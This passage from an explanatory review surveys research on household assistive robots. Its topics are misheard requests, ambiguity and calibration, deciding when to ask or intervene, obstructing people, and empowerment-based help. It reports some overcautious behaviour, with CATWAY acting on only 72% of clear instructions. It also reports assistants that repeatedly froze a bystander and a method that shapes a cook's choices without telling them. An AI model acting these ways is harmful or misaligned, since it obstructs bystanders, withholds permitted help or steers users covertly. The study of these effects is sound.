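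SIFToM identified the right task in 74% of trials, compared with 80% for people and 64% for a standard system that passed its transcript straight to a language model. A more accurate transcript didn't necessarily help, because one wrong word can matter more than several missing ones. Google's Gemini, given only the audio, had the lowest word error rate of any system but also identified the right task in only 64% of trials.

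The wrong guesses also differed in how much trouble they caused. When people misunderstood, they always chose something the task needed, though often in the wrong quantity. SIFToM chose something the task needed in 70% of its errors, and every other system did in fewer than 40%. In 10% of trials, SIFToM's help made the job slower than working alone, compared with 4% for people and more than 18% for the other systems.

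In a demonstration with a real robot, a person put a bowl and milk on the table and asked for the cereal box, but the transcript read "CD box". There was no CD in sight, so SIFToM used the context and fetched the cereal. This safeguard depends on the misheard request looking like a mistake. If someone says "tomato" but the robot clearly hears "potato", and there are potatoes in the kitchen, it may never check what the person is cooking.

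Some newer robots instead largely ignore the words of an instruction. Many use a single trained network to turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested four such systems in simulation by giving them a familiar scene and naming an object other than the usual one. The systems still went for the usual object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials.

*HumanoidToolBench* (2026) found a milder version of this in GR00T N1.7, Nvidia's model for humanoid robots. The model succeeded at a familiar ice-breaking task 77% of the time when told to do it, and 84% when told only "The weather is nice today". Each training scene came with a single task, so the model could learn to choose the task from the scene alone. A high success rate on familiar tasks is therefore weak evidence that a robot will do as it is asked when someone wants something else.

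### Some preferences have not been shown yet

A robot can also know a person's goal but not which object they want. *HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2022) is a test of 10,000 text-only household scenes, built to separate this problem from the others. In each scene, a simulated person works towards a goal, stops partway and asks the robot for something. The robot usually has more than 200 movable objects to choose from. The requests fall into four levels.

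At Level 1, the words alone identify the object. At Level 2, the robot also needs to know the person's goal, as when someone who has been slicing fruit asks for "that one on the table" and means the knife. At Level 3, the robot must also consider why the person chose those words. If a book and a coat would both be useful, and there are books all over the room, including on the sofa, but only one coat, also on the sofa, then someone who asks for "that from the sofa" probably means the book there, because they could have asked for the coat by name.

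At Level 4, even all of this isn't enough for the robot to infer the goal. The person is packing a picnic and needs one more fruit. Any fruit in the fridge would complete the task, but today they want an apple. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum say that some Level 3 requests are also impossible to resolve, because the simulated person chooses words as if the robot already knew the goal.

*Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used the test to evaluate FISER, which first infers what the person wants the robot to do and then plans its actions. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) tested FISER's prompts on newer models, including GPT-5. The table shows the percentage of requests that each fulfilled.

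| Level | People (2024) | Small model trained on the test's scenes, with FISER (2024) | GPT-4 Turbo with FISER (2024) | GPT-5 with FISER (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Words are enough | 100 | 89 | 80 | 81 |
| 2. Goal also needed | 80 | 74 | 36 | 18 |
| 3. Choice of words also matters | 40 | 52 | 18 | 8 |
| 4. Preference not shown | 30 | 43 | 17 | 7 |

The later study used its own sample of scenes and allowed seven steps instead of four or five, so the last two columns can't be used to compare GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5 directly. The fall in success within each column is more informative. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues also ran three weaker models. From the weakest to GPT-5, success rose from 22% to 81% at Level 1, but only from 4% to 7% at Level 4.

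The models failed at Level 2 on requests that people could mostly resolve from the same information. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes handed over things the person had already put away. It also picked a radish for someone making soup because some soups contain radish, though this person's soup didn't. The small model did much better because it had trained on many similar scenes, so better training could remove many of these errors. Models newer than GPT-5 may already make fewer of them.

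The small model beat people at Levels 3 and 4, and a version that also inferred the person's wider plan reached 51% at Level 4. The model had learned what the simulated people tend to want. A home robot could learn a household's habits the same way, but only for choices that come up often enough.

Processing the same information more elaborately is less promising. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues replaced FISER's reasoning steps with a written description and a generated picture of every action the person took. This made no statistically significant difference across four models and four levels.

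The same limit applies to several of the other causes. A stronger model can suggest a goal the designer forgot, or work out that "CD box" meant cereal, but it can't detect a change of mind before the person does or says something different, or tell whether a cook is making a smoothie or a parfait while the cook is still fetching berries.

If a robot has to choose among four kinds of fruit for a person whose tastes it knows nothing about, it will pick the right one only a quarter of the time, however well it reasons. If it watches the person for months and finds that they choose apples on 60% of days, it can be right 60% of the time by always bringing an apple. It will still be wrong every time they want a banana, unless it asks or waits for them to reach for one.

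## Overconfidence under ambiguity, and when to ask

The robot that always brings an apple acts on its best guess, even though that guess is right only 60% of the time. Other robots get the probability itself wrong, computing 95% when 60% would be accurate.

### How a robot can be sure and wrong

The robot with the two plates gave the dining table a probability of two-thirds. If it always acts on the most likely goal, it will carry the plates there just as it would at 99%. Many newer robots choose their movements in a similar way. They run on vision-language-action models, the single networks described earlier. Zollo and Zemel (2025) tested four of these models in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*. At every moment, each model assigns probabilities to possible movements and carries out the most probable one, even if its lead is narrow.

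The probabilities may also be badly calibrated. A well-calibrated robot is right in 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) asked three small current language models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4) whether a robot should carry out written instructions. The internal probabilities of commercial models are often unavailable, so Derner had each model judge every instruction ten times and counted the votes. All ten votes agreed on 74% to 98% of the instructions, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned before answering.

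In a household test, Gemma 4 without reasoning voted ten times out of ten that each of 199 instructions was clear enough to carry out, and it was wrong about 38 of them. Derner warns that some of the 38 may be debatable. If all 38 count as errors, a unanimous vote was right only 81% of the time. By the earlier thresholds, that is accurate enough to justify moving an object, but not throwing away something irreplaceable.

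Training may also favour acting over asking. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain in *VLAConf* that developers usually adapt a vision-language-action model to a task by training it to copy successful demonstrations. A recording of someone fetching a cup rarely includes a pause to ask which cup, so the model gets little practice at asking. Derner also cites work in which these models tended to attempt impossible requests, and a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something over one that refused. That preference could lead developers to reward action, although none of this evidence measures how much rewards in training contribute to models acting instead of asking.

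### How KnowNo decides when to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask for help, even if its language model is badly calibrated. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then scores all five. KnowNo uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction to set a cutoff that the right option's score usually meets, and keeps every option that meets it. If one option remains, the robot acts on it. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

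Suppose a developer collects 19 requests from various homes and notes the score the model gave to the right option each time. The four lowest scores are 0.06, 0.11, 0.18 and 0.22. The developer wants the robot to keep the right option in at least 80% of new cases, so they set the cut-off at the fourth lowest score, 0.22.

This works because the 19 old scores leave 20 gaps where a new one could fall, including those below the lowest and above the highest. If the new request comes from the same mix of homes, the score of its right option is equally likely to fall in any of them. Four gaps lie below 0.22, so the robot will drop the right option in 4 cases out of 20. In general, with N calibration cases and a tolerated error rate ε, the cut-off is the k-th lowest score, where k is (N + 1) × ε rounded down.

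Now someone says "Put the plates on the table" in a home with three tables. In this simplified example, the model lists only the tables and the extra option.

| Option | Score for the request alone | Score if the person adds "the film's starting" |
|---|---|---|
| Dining table | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Coffee table | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| Garden table | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| An option not listed here | 0.07 | 0.04 |

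For the request alone, two options reach the 0.22 cut-off, so the robot asks whether the person means the dining table or the coffee table. Once the person mentions the film, only the coffee table remains and the robot goes there. If the developer wanted 95% instead of 80%, the cut-off would drop to 0.06. The robot would then keep all four options for the request alone, and would ask even after the person mentions the film.

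### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo's guarantee holds even when the model's scores are poor. Ren and colleagues tested it with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the options labelled D and E. KnowNo still reached its target of 85% correct plans, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% when it used a better model.

The guarantee holds on average across the homes and requests that the calibration cases represent. A robot could handle nearly every clear request correctly, fail on half of the ambiguous ones, and still meet an 80% target. The target also counts all errors equally. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. Choosing the metal bowl could start a fire, but it would count the same as putting a plate on the wrong table.

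The guarantee no longer applies if a home differs from the calibration homes. Suppose a family eats in the garden all summer. The garden table still scores 0.12, so every evening the robot rules it out and asks the family to choose between two tables they don't want. When it asks, they can at least tell it to stop. But if they also watch films in the garden and mention the film, the coffee table is the only option left, and the robot carries the plates there without asking.

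The extra option, "an option not listed here", has the same weakness. If the plates are for the neighbour at the door, it is the correct choice, but it scores 0.07, which is below the cut-off, so the robot never offers it. The guarantee accounts for unlisted goals only if they were about as common among the calibration requests as they are in the new home.

One remedy is to recalibrate the robot in each home. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect examples from its owner, who would say what they had meant. They used 400 examples per test, and labeling them took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for tasks with several steps. Few owners would do this willingly, and they might have to repeat it when the family's habits changed.

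In Ren and colleagues' tests, the calibration cases matched the new ones, and KnowNo came close to its targets. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's partly hidden preferences. The target was to complete 75% of trials. The robot completed 74%, compared with 38% when it never asked for help, but it needed help at least once in 92% of trials.

In an office kitchen, a mobile robot with a target of 85% had the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks. Execution errors account for the gap, and the guarantee doesn't cover them because it assumes the robot sees and moves correctly. The robot asked for help in 67% of cases. A simpler method, which added options until their probabilities, as estimated by the model, reached a set total, had to ask in 81% of cases to do equally well.

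### Successors and new kinds of robot

KnowNo used a 2023 language model, and more recent work has extended the idea. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) applied conformal prediction to 60 ambiguous surgical requests. The system resolved 35, flagged 16 as uncertain, and failed on the other 9, about one in five of the requests it did not flag.

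KnowNo treats all errors equally, whereas Derner's method, CATWAY, weights them by severity. It assigns a penalty of 1 point for asking an unnecessary question, 5 for acting on an ambiguous request and 20 for carrying out an unsafe one, then picks whichever of acting, asking or refusing has the lowest expected penalty. To estimate the probabilities, it combines the ten votes with one more answer in which the model rates how ambiguous, infeasible and risky the request is. Derner fitted this combination to 432 labelled household instructions and tested it on 441 others.

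| Method | Average points lost per household instruction |
|---|---|
| Ask the model whether to act, ask or refuse | 0.83 |
| Same, but tell the model the points | 0.57 |
| Conformal prediction on the ten votes | 0.40 |
| CATWAY | 0.28 |

Telling a model how serious its mistakes would be therefore helped, but not as much as using calibrated probabilities. CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions across the household test and two other settings, a production cell and a mobile robot. But this caution also meant that it carried out only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% when the model chose for itself.

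In the two other settings, conformal prediction did about as well as CATWAY, even though Derner had recalibrated neither method. A version of CATWAY that used only the votes did much worse with Gemma 4. Because of the model's errors on household instructions, this version treated even a unanimous vote as doubtful. It asked about every clear instruction in the two other settings, even though all 42 of Gemma 4's unanimous "clear" votes there were right. Poor calibration can make a robot too hesitant as well as too bold. All of these tests used written scenes, so they don't cover mistakes in what a robot sees.

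Vision-language-action models pose a further problem because they assign probabilities to movements. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen movements and checked how well this average predicted success in simulated tasks. It often predicted poorly at the start of a task. Rewording the instruction in 20 ways and averaging the model's confidence across the versions reduced one measure of calibration error by up to about 40%.

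Many leading models can't use this method because they generate whole movement paths without assigning a probability to each step. Huang and colleagues measured how closely the network's internal state resembled its state during successful demonstrations. They then used a small set of labelled successes and failures to convert that resemblance into a probability of success. When the probability was low, the robot handed over to an expert, and it completed more simulated tasks than it did without help.

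Both methods estimate whether the robot will complete the instruction, but not whether it has understood what the person meant. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) separates these two kinds of doubt. As Zollo and Zemel describe it, the robot asks a question when the instruction is unclear and requests hands-on help when it is unsure how to move.

### What a question costs

If KnowNo asked questions as often as it did in the office kitchen, a household that made 20 requests a day would have to answer about 13 questions. The real number would probably be lower, since Ren and colleagues made many of their requests ambiguous on purpose. But in a 2023 experiment that Mirsky summarises in *Bad AI, Good AI*, people rated a robot teammate significantly less helpful when it interrupted them to find out about their task, even when the team's performance had not suffered.

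People who hear too many questions may start saying yes without listening. That would undermine KnowNo's guarantee, which assumes correct answers. In a similar test, Derner had a scripted user confirm unsafe instructions when the robot questioned them, and a cheaper version of CATWAY carried out one instruction it had questioned. Derner suggests monitoring how often people confirm a request unchanged, because a rising share would mean the robot is asking too many questions.

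Better questions can reduce the burden. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) notes that KnowNo does not address how to make questions easy to answer. Its method, for robots that search for objects, takes into account both how much an answer would narrow the search and how people think. For example, if four of the eight mugs on a shelf are blue, asking whether the one the person wants is blue halves the possibilities whatever the answer, and the person doesn't have to listen to a list of eight mugs.

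A robot would have to ask many questions to learn some goals. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for oatmeal. The robot still doesn't know whether to use milk or water, which toppings to add, or in what order to do things.

Some people can't answer a robot's questions. Ghose and colleagues mention disabilities that make it hard to state one's intentions, and moments when a question would interrupt another conversation. Someone with advanced dementia might agree to whatever the robot proposes. A robot that helps such a person needs another way to reduce its uncertainty.

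### Watching longer, or prompting a revealing move

The simplest alternative is to keep monitoring the robot's confidence as it works. Zollo and Zemel found that a robot's confidence became more reliable until about halfway through a task, and then stopped improving or got worse. In one simulated trial, a robot had to put a wine bottle on a rack. Its confidence dropped sharply before it touched the bottle, and it then knocked the bottle over. If it had stopped when its confidence fell, a person could have taken over. But stopping at such drops would also have interrupted some trials that ended well.

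A robot's confidence is less useful late in a task because it refers to the next movement. After knocking over a bottle, a robot can have quite high confidence in its next arm movement even though it has already failed the task.

A robot can start moving while it is still working out what a person wants. *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) describes a simulated person who must pass through locked doors to reach one of two places. Alone, the person needs 17 steps. After the person has taken a few steps towards a blue key, the helper's belief in the right destination rises from 50% to about 80%. The helper sets off for the key while still unsure, unlocks the blue door, and shortens the journey to 11 steps. If the person had turned round, the helper could have changed course before touching anything.

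Ghose and colleagues go further and have the robot choose actions that will make the person's next move more informative. They look for situations in which people with different goals would do different things next, and measure how much those actions differ:

M = Σ D(πᵢ, πⱼ)

Here πᵢ gives the probabilities of the person's next actions under goal i, D is the distance between two such sets of probabilities, and the sum runs over every pair of goals. Suppose the person is making either a salad or a stew, and both need kale and tomatoes. While they still have to fetch the tomatoes, they are equally likely to do so next whichever dish they are making, so M is zero. Once all the ingredients are on the counter, someone making stew might put the kale in the pan next 90% of the time, and someone making salad only 5%. M is then 0.85, and seeing the kale go into the pan multiplies the odds of stew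 by 18.

The robot can make this moment come sooner by fetching the tomatoes itself. It looks four moves ahead and favours steps useful for many recipes, which leaves the distinctive steps to the person. In simulations of 30 recipes averaging about 19 steps, this method caused 0.70 extra steps per meal, compared with 7.02 to 11.0 for three other methods.

The robot had a complete list of the recipes, and the simulated cook never switched dishes. The tests on a real robot were two case studies in which one of the researchers played the cook. The method caused one extra step in the first and three in the second, compared with seven to ten for the alternatives. With this method, the robot also influences what the person does without telling them, because it takes the common steps and leaves them fewer to choose from. Someone who enjoys one of those steps, such as chopping vegetables, might prefer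 that the robot ask first.

### Tests of when to step in

A robot that knows a person's goal must still decide when to help. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated homes. In one scene, a man wrongly believes he knows where the apple is. The robot should wait until he looks for it and can't find it, then bring it from the refrigerator.

The models tested rarely acted. GPT-5.4 stepped in at the right time in 11% of the episodes where someone needed help, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Both usually stayed out of the way when nobody needed help, as any model that rarely acts would. OneThinker did nothing in any episode and still scored 50% on a measure that averages the rate of correct help and the rate of correct silence.

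Zhang and colleagues' own system, MindClaw, keeps separate records of where things are and where each person believes they are. It stepped in at the right time in about 36% of the episodes where help was needed. But it completed only 14% of tasks, compared with 4% for GPT-5.4. MindClaw completed none when the researchers removed its record of beliefs. Some of the models are out of date, and newer ones may do better.

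*Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a real robot, Reachy Mini. The 60 cases covered guidance during an activity, warnings about errors or risks, and interaction with people who might need something. The researchers gave each system a general role without telling it what would happen. Their own system, ProAgent, uses a small model to continually decide whether to respond and a larger one to work out what to say or do.

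The table gives the average timing error in seconds, followed by a score from 0 to 1 for whether the right things happened.

| System | Guidance | Warning | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.6 s; 0.76 | 4.1 s; 0.71 | 11.1 s; 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 | 5.5 s; 0.82 | 1.6 s; 0.83 | 9.2 s; 0.64 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.3 s; 0.48 | 21.4 s; 0.33 | 10.1 s; 0.19 |
| Qwen3.5VL 27B | 11.2 s; 0.75 | 2.4 s; 0.72 | 9.0 s; 0.62 |
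| ProAgent | 1.3 s; 0.91 | 1.3 s; 0.89 | 2.0 s; 0.85 |

An average error of 21 seconds could make a warning about a boiling pot useless, although the figures don't separate early responses from late ones. Slow connections may also have caused some of the error. In a separate test on recorded video, the GPT, Gemini and Claude models took about 15 to 20 seconds to produce their first words, while ProAgent took about one second. Yang and colleagues attribute part of that delay to the network and remote servers. Gemini 3's small error on warnings suggests that such delays don't account for all of the error.

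In the video test, some models responded too often, the opposite problem to MindHelper's. When told what kind of help to give, the GPT, Gemini and Claude models each made at least two responses a minute that matched none of the moments marked for help. ProAgent made about one such response every 25 minutes. The tests used different prompts and scenes, so a model that seems too passive in one home may intervene too often in another.

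ProAgent also had more trouble with the videos than its robot scores suggest. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed moments and needless responses, was 42% when it had a specific objective and 33% when it had only a general role.

In the four recorded examples, the real robot approached people, stayed near them or accompanied them, and a person who had forgotten a phone went back to fetch it. If the robot responds this way at the wrong time, it slightly distracts the person, but a robot arm reaching across the counter at the same moment could block the person's hand.

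## Getting in the way of the person being helped

A robot that misjudges a person's next action can get in their way even when it has correctly identified their goal. Misidentifying the goal makes this more likely, because the robot then can't determine which space and objects to leave alone.

A robot helping in a kitchen can get in a person's way in several ways. It blocks a path when it stops in the gap between the counter and the stove, and it blocks a workspace when it reaches across the chopping board. It duplicates work when it brings two plates to a table where the person has just put two. It may take a tool the person is about to use, for example by carrying the knife to the sink while there are still tomatoes to slice. It may also do the easy part of a job and leave the person the last and hardest part. For example, a robot that can carry pans but can't wash them might stack every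 pan by the sink and leave its owner to scrub them.

People usually work around an obstacle and finish the job, but they take longer. A test that only checks whether they finished will miss most of this harm.

### Slower with a robot than alone

Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) measured that loss in simulated homes in *PARTNR*. PARTNR is a set of 100,000 household tasks, such as moving all the dirty plates to the sink, in 60 virtual houses. The researchers, who worked at Meta, had 129 people steer a simulated human with a keyboard and mouse. The tests compared people working alone, with a second person who steered a simulated robot, and with a robot controlled by a language model. The language model was either Llama 3.1 70B, a large model at the time, or a model about one-ninth its size that the researchers had trained on the larger model's successful attempts.

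| Who did the task | Average steps, first 1,000 tasks | Average steps, second 1,000 tasks | Share of the work the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 3,047 | 3,938 | none |
| Two people, one steering the robot | 2,370 | 2,668 | 59–60% |
| One person and the large-model robot | 4,268 | 4,080 | 12–16% |
| One person and the small-model robot | 3,443 | 3,403 | 26% |

On the first set of tasks, people took 40% longer with the large-model robot than alone, and 13% longer with the small-model robot. Chang and colleagues concluded that such partners make people less efficient. They say the second, harder set confirms this, but in their figures people finished those tasks about 14% faster with the small-model robot than alone. The evidence of a slowdown is consistent for the large-model robot but mixed for the small-model robot.

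Duplicated work explains little of the lost time. When people worked alone on the first set, 9% of actions contributed nothing to the task. The share was 12% or 13% with a robot, and 15% for two people, who finished fastest. The robot's speed seems to have mattered more. On the harder set, the small model completed only 51% of tasks with a simulated human partner, compared with 63% for the large model. But the small model made decisions 8.6 times faster, and real people finished sooner with it. The figures don't show how people spent the extra time, but someone who can't tell whether a slow robot is about to fetch the cups has to wait, check, or fetch them anyway.

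Duplication was a bigger problem when language models controlled both the human and the robot. One agent working alone needed 2,519 steps and wasted 5% of its actions. Two separately controlled agents needed 3,295 steps, wasted 21% of their actions, and sometimes undid finished work. When a single model controlled both agents, they needed 2,298 steps and wasted 4% of their actions. The model could divide the work well as long as it had access to both agents' plans.

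Newer models score higher, but this gap remains. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (Li, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers. The model needed 2,815 steps when it controlled both agents and 4,977 when each agent had its own planner, though the numbers varied widely from task to task. In the most recent tests, in October 2026, DeepSeek V3.2 completed up to 83.6% of PARTNR tasks, compared with 77.5% for Llama 3.1 70B under the same conditions. In all these newer tests, a language model also played the human, so they don't show whether a current robot would still slow a real person down.

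### When clumsy help is still worth having

*Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) reports more favourable results with a different kind of partner. Its test, CHAIC, simulates people with physical limits, such as a child who can't reach high shelves, a wheelchair user, and a frail person moving house. The helper watches through its own camera, works out which objects the person wants, and helps carry them to their destination. The main score is the share of wanted objects that arrive before time runs out.

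The best helper combined GPT-4 with a program that recognises what the person is doing, and it raised the score in all eight tasks. The score rose from 53% to 65% for a person without physical limits, and from 17% to 69% for the frail person moving furniture. In the furniture task, even a helper that picked its plans at random raised the score to 48%, because two agents together can lift what a frail person can't. PARTNR participants could do most tasks alone, so a poor partner could help them less and disrupt more of their work.

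Some of CHAIC's helpers reduced efficiency. One based on GPT-4o lowered the score from 28% to 26% in a task that required putting objects in a high place. In the recordings, when this helper couldn't tell what the person wanted, it kept following them, carried nothing, and sometimes blocked their path. This could explain the lower score, though a difference that small could also be chance. One helper trained in the simulator did worse than no helper in six of the eight tasks, and another did worse in five.

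A helper can also fail by ignoring an obstacle. In one task, furniture stood between the rooms and trapped the wheelchair user. The sensible first move was to clear the way, but the language-model helpers often collected objects by themselves instead.

CHAIC's main score may also overstate how useful its helpers are. In the task without physical limits, only 25% of the objects the GPT-4 helper delivered were ones the person wanted. The score doesn't penalise the other 75%, though in a real home somebody would have to put those objects back.

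### Predicting the partner's next action

If robots get in the way because they don't know what people are about to do, making them predict it might help. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 PARTNR tasks. A simulated human and a robot ran on the same language model, and each had access only to its own observations. The researchers then added three aids in every combination. The first let each agent see what its partner was doing whenever they were in the same room. The second had them exchange information about where objects were. The third required each agent to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own.

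With four language models, this gave 16 comparisons for each aid. The table shows the results of adding one aid at a time to agents that had none. Wasted effort is the share of actions that moved things unnecessarily.

| Language model | Wasted effort, partner unseen → seen | Success, no prediction → prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.3% → 58.5% | 60.9% → 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.4% → 36.5% | 76.0% → 72.9% |
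| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 44.3% → 33.0% | 80.4% → 76.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% → 28.1% | 82.3% → 75.2% |

Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort in all 16 comparisons. Having to predict the partner lowered the success rate in 15 of them, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. In the other, it rose by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error.

Prediction mostly didn't make the agents collide. Wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, because the agents gave way to each other more often. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that the agents committed too early. A robot that wrongly expects the person to bring the cups will leave them alone, so nobody brings them.

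The predictions were also poor, which made them a weak basis for leaving a job to somebody else. Even the best predictor, Llama 3.1 70B, correctly predicted the type of next action, such as picking something up or walking somewhere, only 35% of the time. When both agents had the location of everything in the house, accuracy rose to at most 46%.

These results are stronger evidence against acting on a single unreliable guess than against modelling the partner at all. DeepSeek lost 7.1 points when it predicted its partner's actions with no other aid, but only 2.4 when it could also see its partner and exchange knowledge about objects. The instruction to predict also lengthened the prompt and added a list of the partner's possible actions, so the extra text may have caused some of the harm. The researchers ran each configuration once, and none of the four models is among the strongest of late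 2026.

There is also evidence that modelling the partner helps. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that works in simulated kitchens, estimates which job its partner will do next, and updates that estimate as the partner works. It predicted the partner's job about as accurately as an older language-model method, but it duplicated less work and recovered better when the partner did something unexpected. Agents trained by trial and error did better than both in most of the kitchens.

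A household robot could therefore use a prediction to decide what to do first, and check the prediction before leaving any task undone. If it predicts that the person will bring the cups, it can start with the plates, then check whether the cups have arrived. Szlatincsán and colleagues similarly advise robots to confirm their predictions by observation before acting on them. A drawback is that the robot has to monitor people at home. The researchers suggest limiting this monitoring to coarse descriptions, such as "walking in the hallway", and to times when the robot and person share a room.

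### The robot that finishes first

The same study shows how a robot can do most of a job and still leave its partner to finish it. The robot completed 52% to 61% of the subtasks in each of the 32 runs. But in 25 of them, the simulated human did more of its planning after the robot had finished than the robot did after the human had finished.

This is probably because only the human could clean, fill, pour, or switch things on, and those steps usually come after someone has moved the object. For example, the robot is done once it brings the cups to the kitchen, but the person still has to fill them. Szlatincsán and colleagues warn that such a robot can leave a person the last and hardest part, although they measured who finished last, not how hard the remaining steps were.

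Giving the robot a bigger share of the work wouldn't necessarily help, because it would still run out of things it can do. With all four models, the human spent less time working alone when the agents could see each other and exchange what they knew about objects. In a real kitchen, the order of the robot's tasks could matter too. If it brings the pans that need scrubbing before it puts away the clean plates, the person can start sooner and the two may finish together.

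### Helping without guessing the goal

Another proposal is to stop guessing what the person wants and instead make it easier for them to do whatever they choose. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, base this on empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens next. For a situation s, they define it as

E(s) = max I(A; S | s)

where A is a sequence of actions the person might take and S is the situation at the end of it. I is the mutual information between the two, or how much knowing the actions tells you about the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose among their actions.

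When each action has only one possible result, a person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations they can reach. Someone who can get to any of eight spots in a kitchen within ten steps has an empowerment of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If a robot parks in the gap by the stove and cuts off four of those spots, their empowerment falls to 2 bits. If the robot instead opens a door that puts eight more spots within reach, it rises to 4. Opening a second door to the same room adds nothing, because the person could already reach those spots.

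Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference on a small grid. Heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person, and a helper could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go. When the goal-inferring helper had a list of two goals that included the right one, the person always reached the goal, in 2.6 steps on average. When the right goal was missing from the list, the person reached it in 55% of trials. With the helper that maximised empowerment, the person always reached the goal but needed 4.8 steps on average.

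The goal-inferring helper sometimes pushed a block onto the square the person was heading for. The person then stood beside the block and waited, so the helper got no new evidence about their goal and never corrected itself. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment at that moment would have freed the person, and they suggest combining it with goal inference.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) later refined the measure to "effective empowerment", which counts the influence a person has through the way they actually behave, rather than the most they could have. The paper also extended the method to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and proved that, under certain assumptions, raising a person's effective empowerment guarantees a minimum level of average success at their goals.

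Two of those assumptions fit a home badly. The first is that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all situations, but most households strongly prefer some situations to others. The second is that the person can eventually reach any situation from any other, but nobody can undo breaking a vase.

A robot guided by empowerment also leaves much of the work undone. It will clear the way to both tables, but it has no reason to put the plates on either. This suits someone who can lay the table and mainly needs the robot out of the way, but it does little for someone who can't carry plates and needs the robot to find out which table they mean.

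### When helping one person obstructs another

Both methods look after one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, asked what happens to a bystander who shares the space. They say that an assistant disempowers a bystander when

D = J(reference) − J(assistant)

is greater than zero. J is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over a whole run, with later moments counting slightly less. The reference is an assistant that acts at random in the same surroundings.

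Yang and colleagues generated small grids, each with a user, a bystander, an assistant, and boxes that block the way. Some assistants occupied a square and could move only the boxes next to them, while others had no body and could move any box. The researchers trained each assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to get the user to their goal. The table shows the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

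| Assistant | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Body, can only push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Body, can push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| No body, can move any box | 31% | 58% |
| No body, can also freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Having a body made a clear difference only for the assistants that maximised the user's empowerment. Among those that could both push and pull, or move any box, the rate was 56% with a body and 31% without. Assistants that pursued the user's goal had much the same rate either way. The assistants without a body could also reach every box, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of taking up space. Yang and colleagues think that being able to reach every box gave these assistants more ways to help the user without harming anyone else.

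The researchers looked at how the obstruction came about in the layouts with the greatest losses. One assistant with a body pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and ended up standing on the goal for the rest of the run. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it until the user came that way. Assistants without a body couldn't stand in anyone's way, but one left a bystander shut in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

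The 96% came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three time steps. When the bystander tried to move near the user, the assistants pursuing the user's goal repeatedly froze it. According to the paper's appendix, these assistants could observe the user's goal. A robot can therefore obstruct a flatmate without misreading what its user wants.

The percentages are a poor guide to how often this would happen in a home. The grids measured five squares by five, and the program that generated them was designed to start the user in places where boxes could trap them. The empowerment estimates covered only the next three steps. Any loss of influence counted, however small, and it was measured against an assistant acting at random, which might have freed a trapped bystander by luck. The bystanders also never adapted, whereas a flatmate would soon complain or switch the robot off.

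The difference between the two objectives is more informative because the layouts were the same for both. It suggests that designers can reduce the harm by changing the robot's objective. Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, using 106 layouts in which an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached their own goals less often. A household would have to decide how much slower its robot may be for the sake of others in the kitchen, and the robot would need to know what each of them can do.

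## Shared control that steers toward the wrong target

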